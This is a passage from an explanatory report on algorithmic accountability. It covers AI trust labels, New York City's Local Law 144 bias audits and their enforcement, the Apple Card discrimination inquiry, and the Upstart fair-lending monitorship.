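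A missing label would be stronger evidence of an unfair model if lenders with fair models were more likely to apply, but small lenders might lack a label only because they could not afford an audit. De Almeida and colleagues raise a related concern that slow or biased certification could penalize trustworthy systems that do not yet have a label.

People may also give unlabeled systems too much credit. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart refrigerators and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label indicating low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Higher levels raised people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and how much they thought it was worth. They rated unlabeled products about the same as those with an intermediate label. The two experiments are compatible, because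 people's cognitive trust in the unlabeled system was 3.92, close to the middle of the seven-point scale, even after they had seen a labeled one.

A graded label can signal that a product deserves less trust, while a seal of approval can do so only by being absent. The European Union uses graded energy labels for appliances, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) evaluates similar labels for AI models, which show how a model trades off qualities such as accuracy and energy use. But a bank would have little reason to display a poor grade voluntarily. In interviews that OwnYourAI summarizes, experts and lay users agreed that certification of high-risk AI should be mandatory, with frequent rechecks.

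### When a certified system makes mistakes

The experiments described so far measured trust in systems that did not exist or that participants never used. People trusted MyJob more when it had a label, although it did not really screen applications and nobody had audited it. The gain reflects how persuasive the label was, and would have been the same for a real system that deserved no trust. Several of the Swiss interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

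People who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may become less vigilant and supervise it less closely, according to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025). Magdalena Wischnewski, who led the 2024 seal study, and her colleagues tested this in 2026. In their experiment, summarized in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. The researchers varied between participants whether the AI was certified and whether it was reliable.

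Before anyone used the system, certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance, meaning how carefully people intended to watch for errors, from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected either, and the system's reliability mattered most.

The label still affected trust indirectly. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified system with the same faults, and that disappointment reduced their trust. A company that certifies a weak product may therefore end up worse off, at least with customers who can see its mistakes. People in the forecasting experiments also lost confidence in a model after watching it err, but here the certificate had raised their expectations first.

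People who used an unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often when the system was certified. OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also means rejecting wrong advice. A person who accepted every suggestion would follow all of the correct advice along with all of the mistakes. The summary reports an improvement only in following correct advice, so the result does not show that certification made people better at telling good advice from bad.

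People need enough experience with a system to correct misplaced trust in it. Someone who uses a diagnostic tool all day sees many of its answers and may find out which were wrong. A loan applicant sees only the decision about herself, so she is like the participants before they used the system, when the certificate made them more trusting and less watchful.

Her protection then depends on the certifier, and she may be unable to tell a strict one from a lax one, since both labels could list the same seven requirements. In the example of the 100 lenders, suppose that a lax certifier passes nine of every 10 fair models and eight of every 10 unfair ones. If all the lenders apply, 85 get the label, and only 45 of those models, or 53%, are fair, compared with 90% of the models that the strict certifier labels.

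A label can also stay in place after the system it certifies has changed. The Digital Trust Label requires audits during its three-year term, which would give auditors a chance to notice changes to a model. Know Center bases its seal on an assessment during a research or prototype phase, before customers depend on the finished product. After such an assessment, a bank could retrain its lending model and still display the same seal on its website.

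Scharowski and colleagues recommend publishing performance figures on or alongside labels. For a lender, these could include the model's error rate and impact ratio, with the test date.

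## Published bias audits: New York City's Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the public can read a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues call it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms in *Null Compliance* (2024). They write that the law rests on the expectation that applicants who can see the results will avoid biased tools, which gives employers and vendors a reason to offer fairer ones.

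The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records two drafts and two public hearings before the final version. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

### What the law requires

DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to assess people for jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, or for remote jobs attached to one. This includes screening, so the law can apply to a program that sorts résumés even if a person makes the final choice. It does not apply to a program that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because the people it finds or invites are not yet candidates.

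The program must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a program meets this test under DCWP's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached. The law would therefore cover an employer that bases 60% of its decision on a résumé scorer and 40% on an interview, but not one that uses the same scorer with the weights reversed. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the test, and Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

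An employer that considers its tool covered then needs an auditor. DCWP does not keep a list of approved auditors. Auditors must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor, and they must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it was done.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selected people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, and compares the rates as impact ratios. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The data normally come from the employer's own past use of the tool, but employers can pool their data with those of other companies that use it. If there is too little history for a statistically significant audit, the auditor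 can use test data. DCWP sets no standard for test data and lets the auditor decide how much history is enough. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they are not allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and impact ratios for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and DCWP says that an employer does not have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

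Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool and state which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the company's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, but DCWP does not require employers to offer the right to "opt out" that DLA Piper describes. Applicants without an accommodation can avoid the tool only by not applying. The law requires a bias audit, the safeguard that job seekers in the 2026 hiring experiment valued least, but not human review, which they valued more.

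Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. Assuming one violation a day, they put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

### Why a missing report proves little

Fleischer-Black's early search, reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found published results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues then searched more systematically. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, but did not submit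 applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them.

The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers. Of those employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and 14 of the 267 had posted a report. Eleven employers in the whole sample had posted both documents.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations when an employer has posted nothing that an investigator can find:

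- It does not use a covered tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It uses one but has decided that the law does not apply.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor.
- It had an audit and chose not to publish the results.
- It had an audit but sends its notices by email or post.
- It posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outsider cannot tell an employer in the first group, which has done nothing wrong, from one in the fifth, which has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If 20 of the 267 employers used covered tools, the 14 with reports would represent a compliance rate of 70%. If 200 did, the rate would be 7%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many used covered tools, and the law lets each company decide whether its own tools are covered.

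When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but they did not have to provide evidence. One employer had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Another company had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Employers also have a reason not to post an unfavorable audit, since a low impact ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that could cost far more than the city's fine. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some auditors also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's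 threshold of 0.8. Before the study began, one company had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, and it did not answer when the researchers asked why. The researchers consider this evidence consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it, since the tools in the posted reports might be better than average.

The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for unequal effects may have reduced the federal part of this risk. Employers could still face private lawsuits and cases under state and city law, so their lawyers might still advise against publishing.

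### What the published reports contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports. These contained 116 separate audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

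| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The law compares each group with the most selected one, so an impact ratio should never exceed 1. Auditors produced ratios above 1 because they disagreed over which groups were eligible for the comparison. As a result, even the law's simplest formula gave inconsistent results.

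The last row is compatible with the earlier study, which found few low ratios. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while the 53% counts audits, and a single low ratio among dozens is enough to include an audit. The later study also covers more reports. All its low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the group-level comparisons with a low ratio, the tool had favored white applicants over a group of nonwhite applicants.

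Missing data could change many of the results. In a hypothetical audit, a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. If all 20 were women whom the tool selected, women did slightly better than men. If all 20 were women whom it rejected, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

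About 16% of the 44 reports used test data instead of data from real hiring. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate, so even a tool that discriminated badly would have passed either audit.

The audits of HireVue's hiring tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, because the law allows audits to pool data from several employers. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit cannot tell how many of the people in it applied to JetBlue.

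The median test for scoring tools can also miss bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of those are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33. The audit would not have to report that ratio. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Local Law 144* that a comparison at the median cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution.

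### Who writes them

Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which became one of the busiest auditors under the law. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors. Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%) together wrote more than half of the reports.

Auditors can satisfy the law with very different amounts of work. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who have published reports under the law, proposes checking a company's governance and risk assessment as well as its impact ratios. By contrast, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from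 their company, Eticas.ai, that automates the legally required tests. They also warn that the law's approach to data and metrics has serious limits.

An employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the longer version. It could also look for an auditor likely to reach a favorable conclusion, which Gerchick and colleagues call "opinion shopping". They do not show that employers have done this, but some published conclusions were generous. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Another audit used only test data, and its dashboard showed every result in green. A vendor stated that its audit had ensured its screening was not influenced by "any biases", though the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in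 each group.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports the same main findings. It comes from DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

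DCWP reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. Nobody had fully investigated these, but the difference is still large. DLA Piper's account suggests a reason for it. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the technical experts available elsewhere in the city government.

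DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, about automated hiring tools. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Two complaints are weak evidence of compliance when most callers are sent elsewhere. Complaints would probably be rare even if the phone line worked, because DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type and details of any notice. An applicant whose employer illegally gave no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used.

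Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. But Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used it. DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It would not commit to studying why there were so few complaints, creating a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigating the potential violations the state had found.

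### Could a job seeker use a posted audit?

Job applicants who want to avoid biased hiring tools may struggle to find the audits. The Cornell students often failed to find a report in their 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Employers had put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. An applicant who spent half an hour on each of 20 employers would search for 10 hours and find nothing most of the time.

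A job seeker who found a report would probably see a PDF with tables of selection rates and impact ratios. Wright and colleagues examined 13 distinct reports and concluded that none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The law does not even require an employer to explain that a lower ratio means a larger gap between groups.

Comparing employers would be harder still. Ratios of 0.92 at one company and 0.85 at another might differ because they cover different jobs or years, or because they were calculated from other companies' applicants. She would also need to know what ratios the employers' recruiters produce without the tool, which no law requires employers to publish. If recruiters at the second company would have produced a ratio of 0.70, its tool is an improvement.

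A job applicant who reads the report has few options. She can decide not to apply, but she then loses a chance at the job, while the employer loses one applicant among many. She can ask for a different process if she has a disability or another legal ground. She can report a missing audit to DCWP, or file a discrimination claim with the city's Commission on Human Rights. A posted ratio might support that claim, although it describes groups and does not show how the tool treated her.

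Across the reports that Wright and colleagues analyzed, employers had left out 20% of the impact ratios because the group was below the 2% threshold, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people. The threshold has a statistical reason, since a ratio based on three applicants means very little, but it often leaves Native American applicants with no figure for their own group.

### What publication made possible

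The best defense of the law is that outsiders found all these faults. Because employers had to post their audit reports, Wright and colleagues could count them, and Gerchick and colleagues could identify the random scores, duplicated results and missing data. Gerchick and colleagues also released their dataset so that others can check the work. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP's 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had published. Those lists gave the state auditors a set of audits to compare with the agency's verdicts. If employers had sent their audits only to DCWP, the public might have heard that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, with no independent research to cast doubt on that result.

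This benefit reaches job seekers indirectly, through researchers, journalists and lawyers who have time to read the reports. Wright and colleagues see another benefit within the companies. An employer that has to commission an audit must find out which tools it uses, record their outcomes and consider whether it needs the tools. The company that dropped its tools for New York jobs may be an example. Wright and colleagues add that using fewer algorithms does not necessarily reduce discrimination, since nobody measures bias among the recruiters who take over.

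Several of the faults have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it, which would remove most of the discretion behind null compliance. Both research teams want a central public collection of audits in a standard format. Gerchick and colleagues would also require employers to register an audit before using a tool and to keep old reports online. A new report often replaces the old one at the same web address, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

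Even with a public collection, some employers will publish nothing if publishing a poor ratio invites a lawsuit and publishing nothing risks a modest fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that legal protection for employers that publish might make them more willing to do so, and that a minimum ratio would give the law its own standard, though any particular minimum would be somewhat arbitrary.

### The city's response in 2026

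Enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that its new Research and Analytics Division can support complex investigations. The firm advises clients to inventory their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine represented the administration at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI in October, and the administration's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

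DCWP has priorities other than hiring tools. The rule on automated systems that it proposed in October concerns customer service chatbots, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The rule would let customers choose to talk to a person, an option Local Law 144 does not give most job applicants. In August, DCWP's web page on the hiring law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

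A City Council bill introduced in 2026 would address the complaints problem by creating an office for AI with its own online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, Hoodline reports. The Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those that Local Law 144 covers, affect employees. Neither measure stops employers from deciding for themselves that their tools are not covered by Local Law 144.

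## Who checks a lender: the Apple Card inquiry and the Upstart monitorship

New York City's hiring law makes audit figures public, though they are flawed. Bank examiners usually check credit models in private, but two investigations of American lenders were more public. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers, examined the Apple Card and published its conclusions. A law firm monitored the online lending platform Upstart under an agreement between the company and its critics, and also published much of its reasoning.

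### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple's advertisements said the card came from Apple and not from a bank, but Goldman Sachs decided who got one and with what credit limit. Most applicants never see anyone else's offer, but spouses can compare theirs. In November 2019 a software entrepreneur, identified in Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not* as David Heinemeier Hansson, complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's and that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", as quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

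Within days Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their terms. DFS opened an investigation into whether the bank had discriminated against women.

### What the regulator tested

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the period between the card's launch and the first complaints. It looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that ignores sex still produces unequal results, which can be unlawful if the lender cannot justify the policy.

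DFS used regression analysis to estimate the gap between men's and women's outcomes after accounting for other differences between them. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes and found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. DFS also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and the bank could do so every time, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. DFS did not explain in its report why Goldman Sachs nevertheless matched the limits of the two wives whose husbands had complained on Twitter.

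DFS criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. American law requires lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, so customers with surprisingly small limits had no right to an explanation and, at first, no quick way to appeal. DFS thought the bank had rushed the launch and was unprepared for customers who were surprised by its model's decisions. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced Path to Apple Card, which gives some refused applicants a list of steps that lead to approval, such as reducing their debts. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The program tells applicants what they can change, and Binns and colleagues found that people accepted refusals more readily when they learned this.

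Outsiders could not recheck the central finding because the 18-page report omits the data, the factors in the regression, the size of any remaining gap between men and women, and the margin of error. The choice of factors could decide the result. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants with long credit histories and 20% of those with short ones, whatever their sex. If 120 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women have long histories, it approves 100 men and 70 women. A regression that accounts for credit history will find no difference between the sexes, yet the impact ratio (women's approval rate divided by men's) is 0.70.

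One question in a disparate-impact case would be whether the bank needs to give credit history so much weight. The DFS report does not make clear how DFS dealt with that question, and it describes no search for a model that would have served Goldman Sachs as well with more equal results. DFS acknowledged that lawful credit scores can carry past discrimination forward, and that clearing the Apple Card did not show that women have equal access to credit.

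### The Upstart agreement

Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for loans that banks and investors fund. Its model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early, using data that include the applicant's education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, concluded that borrowers from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and Democratic senators wrote to the company with their own concerns.

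That December, Upstart, SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organization, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The contract, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, was to run for two years after the first report. Relman Colfax and its statistical experts issued four public reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

Before the testing started, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges whose students are predominantly from one racial minority would, as a group, look no worse than other colleges.

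The monitor first looked for proxies, variables that help the model mainly because they stand in for a characteristic such as race. It found no single variable that was likely to be a proxy, but its method could not examine the combinations of variables that a machine learning model forms internally. It then compared approval rates without adjusting for applicants' creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute. A regression like the one in the credit history example would have missed gaps in these rates.

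Relman Colfax treated any impact ratio below 0.90 as large enough to investigate, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Among the groups it assessed, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90, and the gaps in interest rates were too small to matter by the firm's standards. The firm said that such a disparity is common in credit models and does not in itself prove a violation. Upstart called its model one of the fairest on the market and attributed unequal approvals to decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

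### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the legal test the monitor applied, a lender whose model disadvantages a group has to show that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. Even then, the lender may be breaking the law if another model, known as a less discriminatory alternative, would meet the need about as well with a smaller disparity. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the firm searched for such an alternative by retraining Upstart's model many times with different sets of variables and settings, then recording each version's prediction error and impact ratios.

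In an invented example, a lender choosing between models measures error as the average gap, in dollars per loan, between predicted and actual repayments. It tests its current model and two alternatives on the same five batches of past borrowers.

| | Current model | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Black applicants approved | 40% | 44% | 47% |
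| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Error, batch 1 | $100 | $104 | $114 |
| Error, batch 2 | $120 | $125 | $136 |
| Error, batch 3 | $90 | $93 | $106 |
| Error, batch 4 | $110 | $114 | $124 |
| Error, batch 5 | $80 | $84 | $95 |
| Average error | $100 | $104 | $115 |

The current model's error varies from $80 to $120 across the five batches, so another five would probably give a somewhat different average. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is about $7. The monitor accepts any alternative whose average error is within one standard error of the current model's, so the limit here is $107. Alternative A passes, and the lender should adopt it. Alternative B would nearly equalize approvals, but its error exceeds the limit.

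The standard error for Upstart's real model was 10 points on a measure that the public report does not define. The monitor focused on two alternative models, both of which raised approval rates for Black applicants.

| Estimated change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in points | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

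Model 4 would have brought every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was too high for the monitor, Relman Colfax, to recommend it. Model 2's error was within the limit, and it predicted defaults as well as the existing model did. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked Upstart to apply the method to later versions instead.

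All these error estimates leave out refused applicants who would have repaid, because Upstart's records cover only approved applicants who took the loan.

### Why the monitorship ended in disagreement

Upstart objected to the way the monitor compared models, and compares them batch by batch instead. In the invented example, Alternative A is worse than the current model on all five batches, by between $3 and $5. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so Upstart's approach would count Alternative A as less accurate, although the monitor's rule accepts it.

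Upstart's method is better for determining which model is more accurate. A batch of unpredictable borrowers raises both models' errors, and comparing the models within each batch removes that effect. But a lender can be sure that a difference exists and still find it too small to matter. The monitor tested an alternative that was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five portions of the data. Relman Colfax interpreted the result cautiously, partly because it had used the later loans to choose which variables to drop.

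The monitor's rule is also flawed because it permits a smaller loss of accuracy when a lender tests its model on more data, which shrinks the standard error. Relman Colfax estimated that testing on 15 batches instead of five would have cut the permitted loss from 10 points to about five, though Upstart's business needs would have been the same. Model 2 would still have barely passed.

Financial results measure business need more directly, but they do not settle the dispute either. Upstart would collect more fees under Model 2 because more people would take loans, while its banks and investors would expect 3.6% less profit. Upstart argues that it depends on their capital and that they are very sensitive to accuracy. But the profit estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and the monitor found signs that this model overpredicts defaults.

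Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warns that a lender that insists on equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. Engineers have already tuned the existing model to be as accurate as possible, so alternatives are usually slightly less accurate. Testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart says its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. The firm concedes that a court might side with Upstart, and it knew of no ruling on a comparable case.

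Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before every model update. Citing cost, it planned to use its newest search technique only when ratios fell below 0.80. It also proposed a program of lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which LDF, SBPC and the monitor declined to endorse. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) describes the monitorship as ending "amid impasse".

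Unlike the Apple Card report, the Upstart reports let readers follow this argument and take a side, though not redo the calculations. The public version of the 2022 report omits the definition of the error measure, Upstart's fees and many test results, including how far Model 2 raised the impact ratios. But LDF and SBPC, which had raised the concerns about Upstart, received a confidential version. This offers a skeptical reader some reassurance, because both groups had reason to object if the public version misrepresented the evidence.

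### No evidence on public trust

Neither the DFS report nor the monitor's final report contains evidence that its findings changed public trust. DFS thought that a perceived lack of transparency had undermined consumers' trust that credit decisions were fair, according to Banking Dive, but it did not publish any measure of trust before or after its inquiry. Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, describes its influence on specialists, saying that researchers and advocacy groups cited its reports and that some private companies used them to improve their own testing.

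The experiments on certification labels suggest that any effect would depend on whether people trusted the examiner. People would also have to hear about the findings. The Apple Card complaints spread on Twitter, but the dispute about Upstart's accuracy takes patience to follow.

### Arguments for keeping examinations confidential

Lenders have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. Upstart sells its predictions, and a rival that obtained the model could copy them. Relman Colfax, the monitor, suspected that many other companies would have refused to share what Upstart shared. A regulator can demand evidence from a reluctant lender and promise to protect it, whereas a private monitor needs the lender's consent. The safeguards for Upstart's secrets also made the monitor's testing much slower than a regulator's private examination would have been.

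Publishing the Apple Card data could also have exposed the finances of hundreds of thousands of applicants, even with their names deleted. Someone who knew a neighbor's salary and mortgage might be able to pick out the right record. This is a strong reason not to post raw files, but other outside checks are still possible. Relman Colfax suggests letting selected researchers work with sensitive data in secure environments. It also points out that the United States already publishes records of individual mortgage applications, and would like similar records for car loans, credit cards and student loans.

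A bank's engineers might tell an examiner about a flaw that they would never put in a document plaintiffs' lawyers could read. Some New York City employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them, which suggests that companies do hold back when the information would be public. Private examinations can also get problems fixed early. DFS says that in a single year its examiners found and corrected improper practices at other institutions, such as giving staff too much discretion over loan applications. It does not name the institutions, so their customers never learned of the problems.

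During part of this period, the CFPB required Upstart to announce significant model changes in advance, test for adverse impact, report the results to the bureau and research less discriminatory alternatives. These duties resemble the monitor's recommendations, but Upstart reported to the bureau and not to the public.

Finally, secrecy may prevent gaming, since applicants who knew the model's formula might fake whatever it rewards. This is a reason to hide the formula, but not an impact ratio of 0.88, which applicants couldn't use to get a loan. Some behavior that looks like gaming is also welcome, such as paying bills on time, which Path to Apple Card coaches people to do. Lenders could also tune a model to pass an examiner's exact test while leaving other disparities in place. Relman Colfax still wants regulators to publish their methods, because lenders are spending money on compliance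 without knowing what regulators expect.

### Arguments against

When only the regulator sees the evidence, the public has to trust the regulator, and Consumer Reports and Pew Research Center found that many Americans doubt that government oversight of AI works. Readers of the Apple Card report have little way to tell whether DFS's regression was careful or crude. New York City employers had to publish their bias audits, so state auditors could check the conclusions of the city agency enforcing the rule and find potential violations it had missed. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course, requiring some disclosure to the public and more to the authorities.

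When only a regulator reviews a lender, the result also depends on what the regulator counts as a violation. That definition can change with the government, as it did in American lending in 2025 and 2026.

### Disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* points out that an executive order does not itself change the law, but bank supervisors soon changed their practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its fair lending guidance on July 14. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration followed on August 29 and September 4, according to letters that Senate Democrats sent the three agencies in February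 2026. The senators argued that the change "ties examiners' hands" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

A national bank could therefore have passed one examination in June 2025 and another that autumn under different standards. The agencies announced the change, but the public could not learn which banks would have failed under the old standard.

The CFPB then rewrote Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau adopted it without changing its substance. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act's text contains no language about effects, that the old rule relied on congressional reports instead of the text, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, which are based on unequal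 effects. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and says the Supreme Court read that wording in favor of such claims in an employment case. It adds that Congress amended the Act repeatedly over 50 years without rejecting disparate-impact claims.

Under the new rule, a lender may still be liable if it chose a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex in order to favor or disadvantage people. It is no longer liable for an unintended disparity. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

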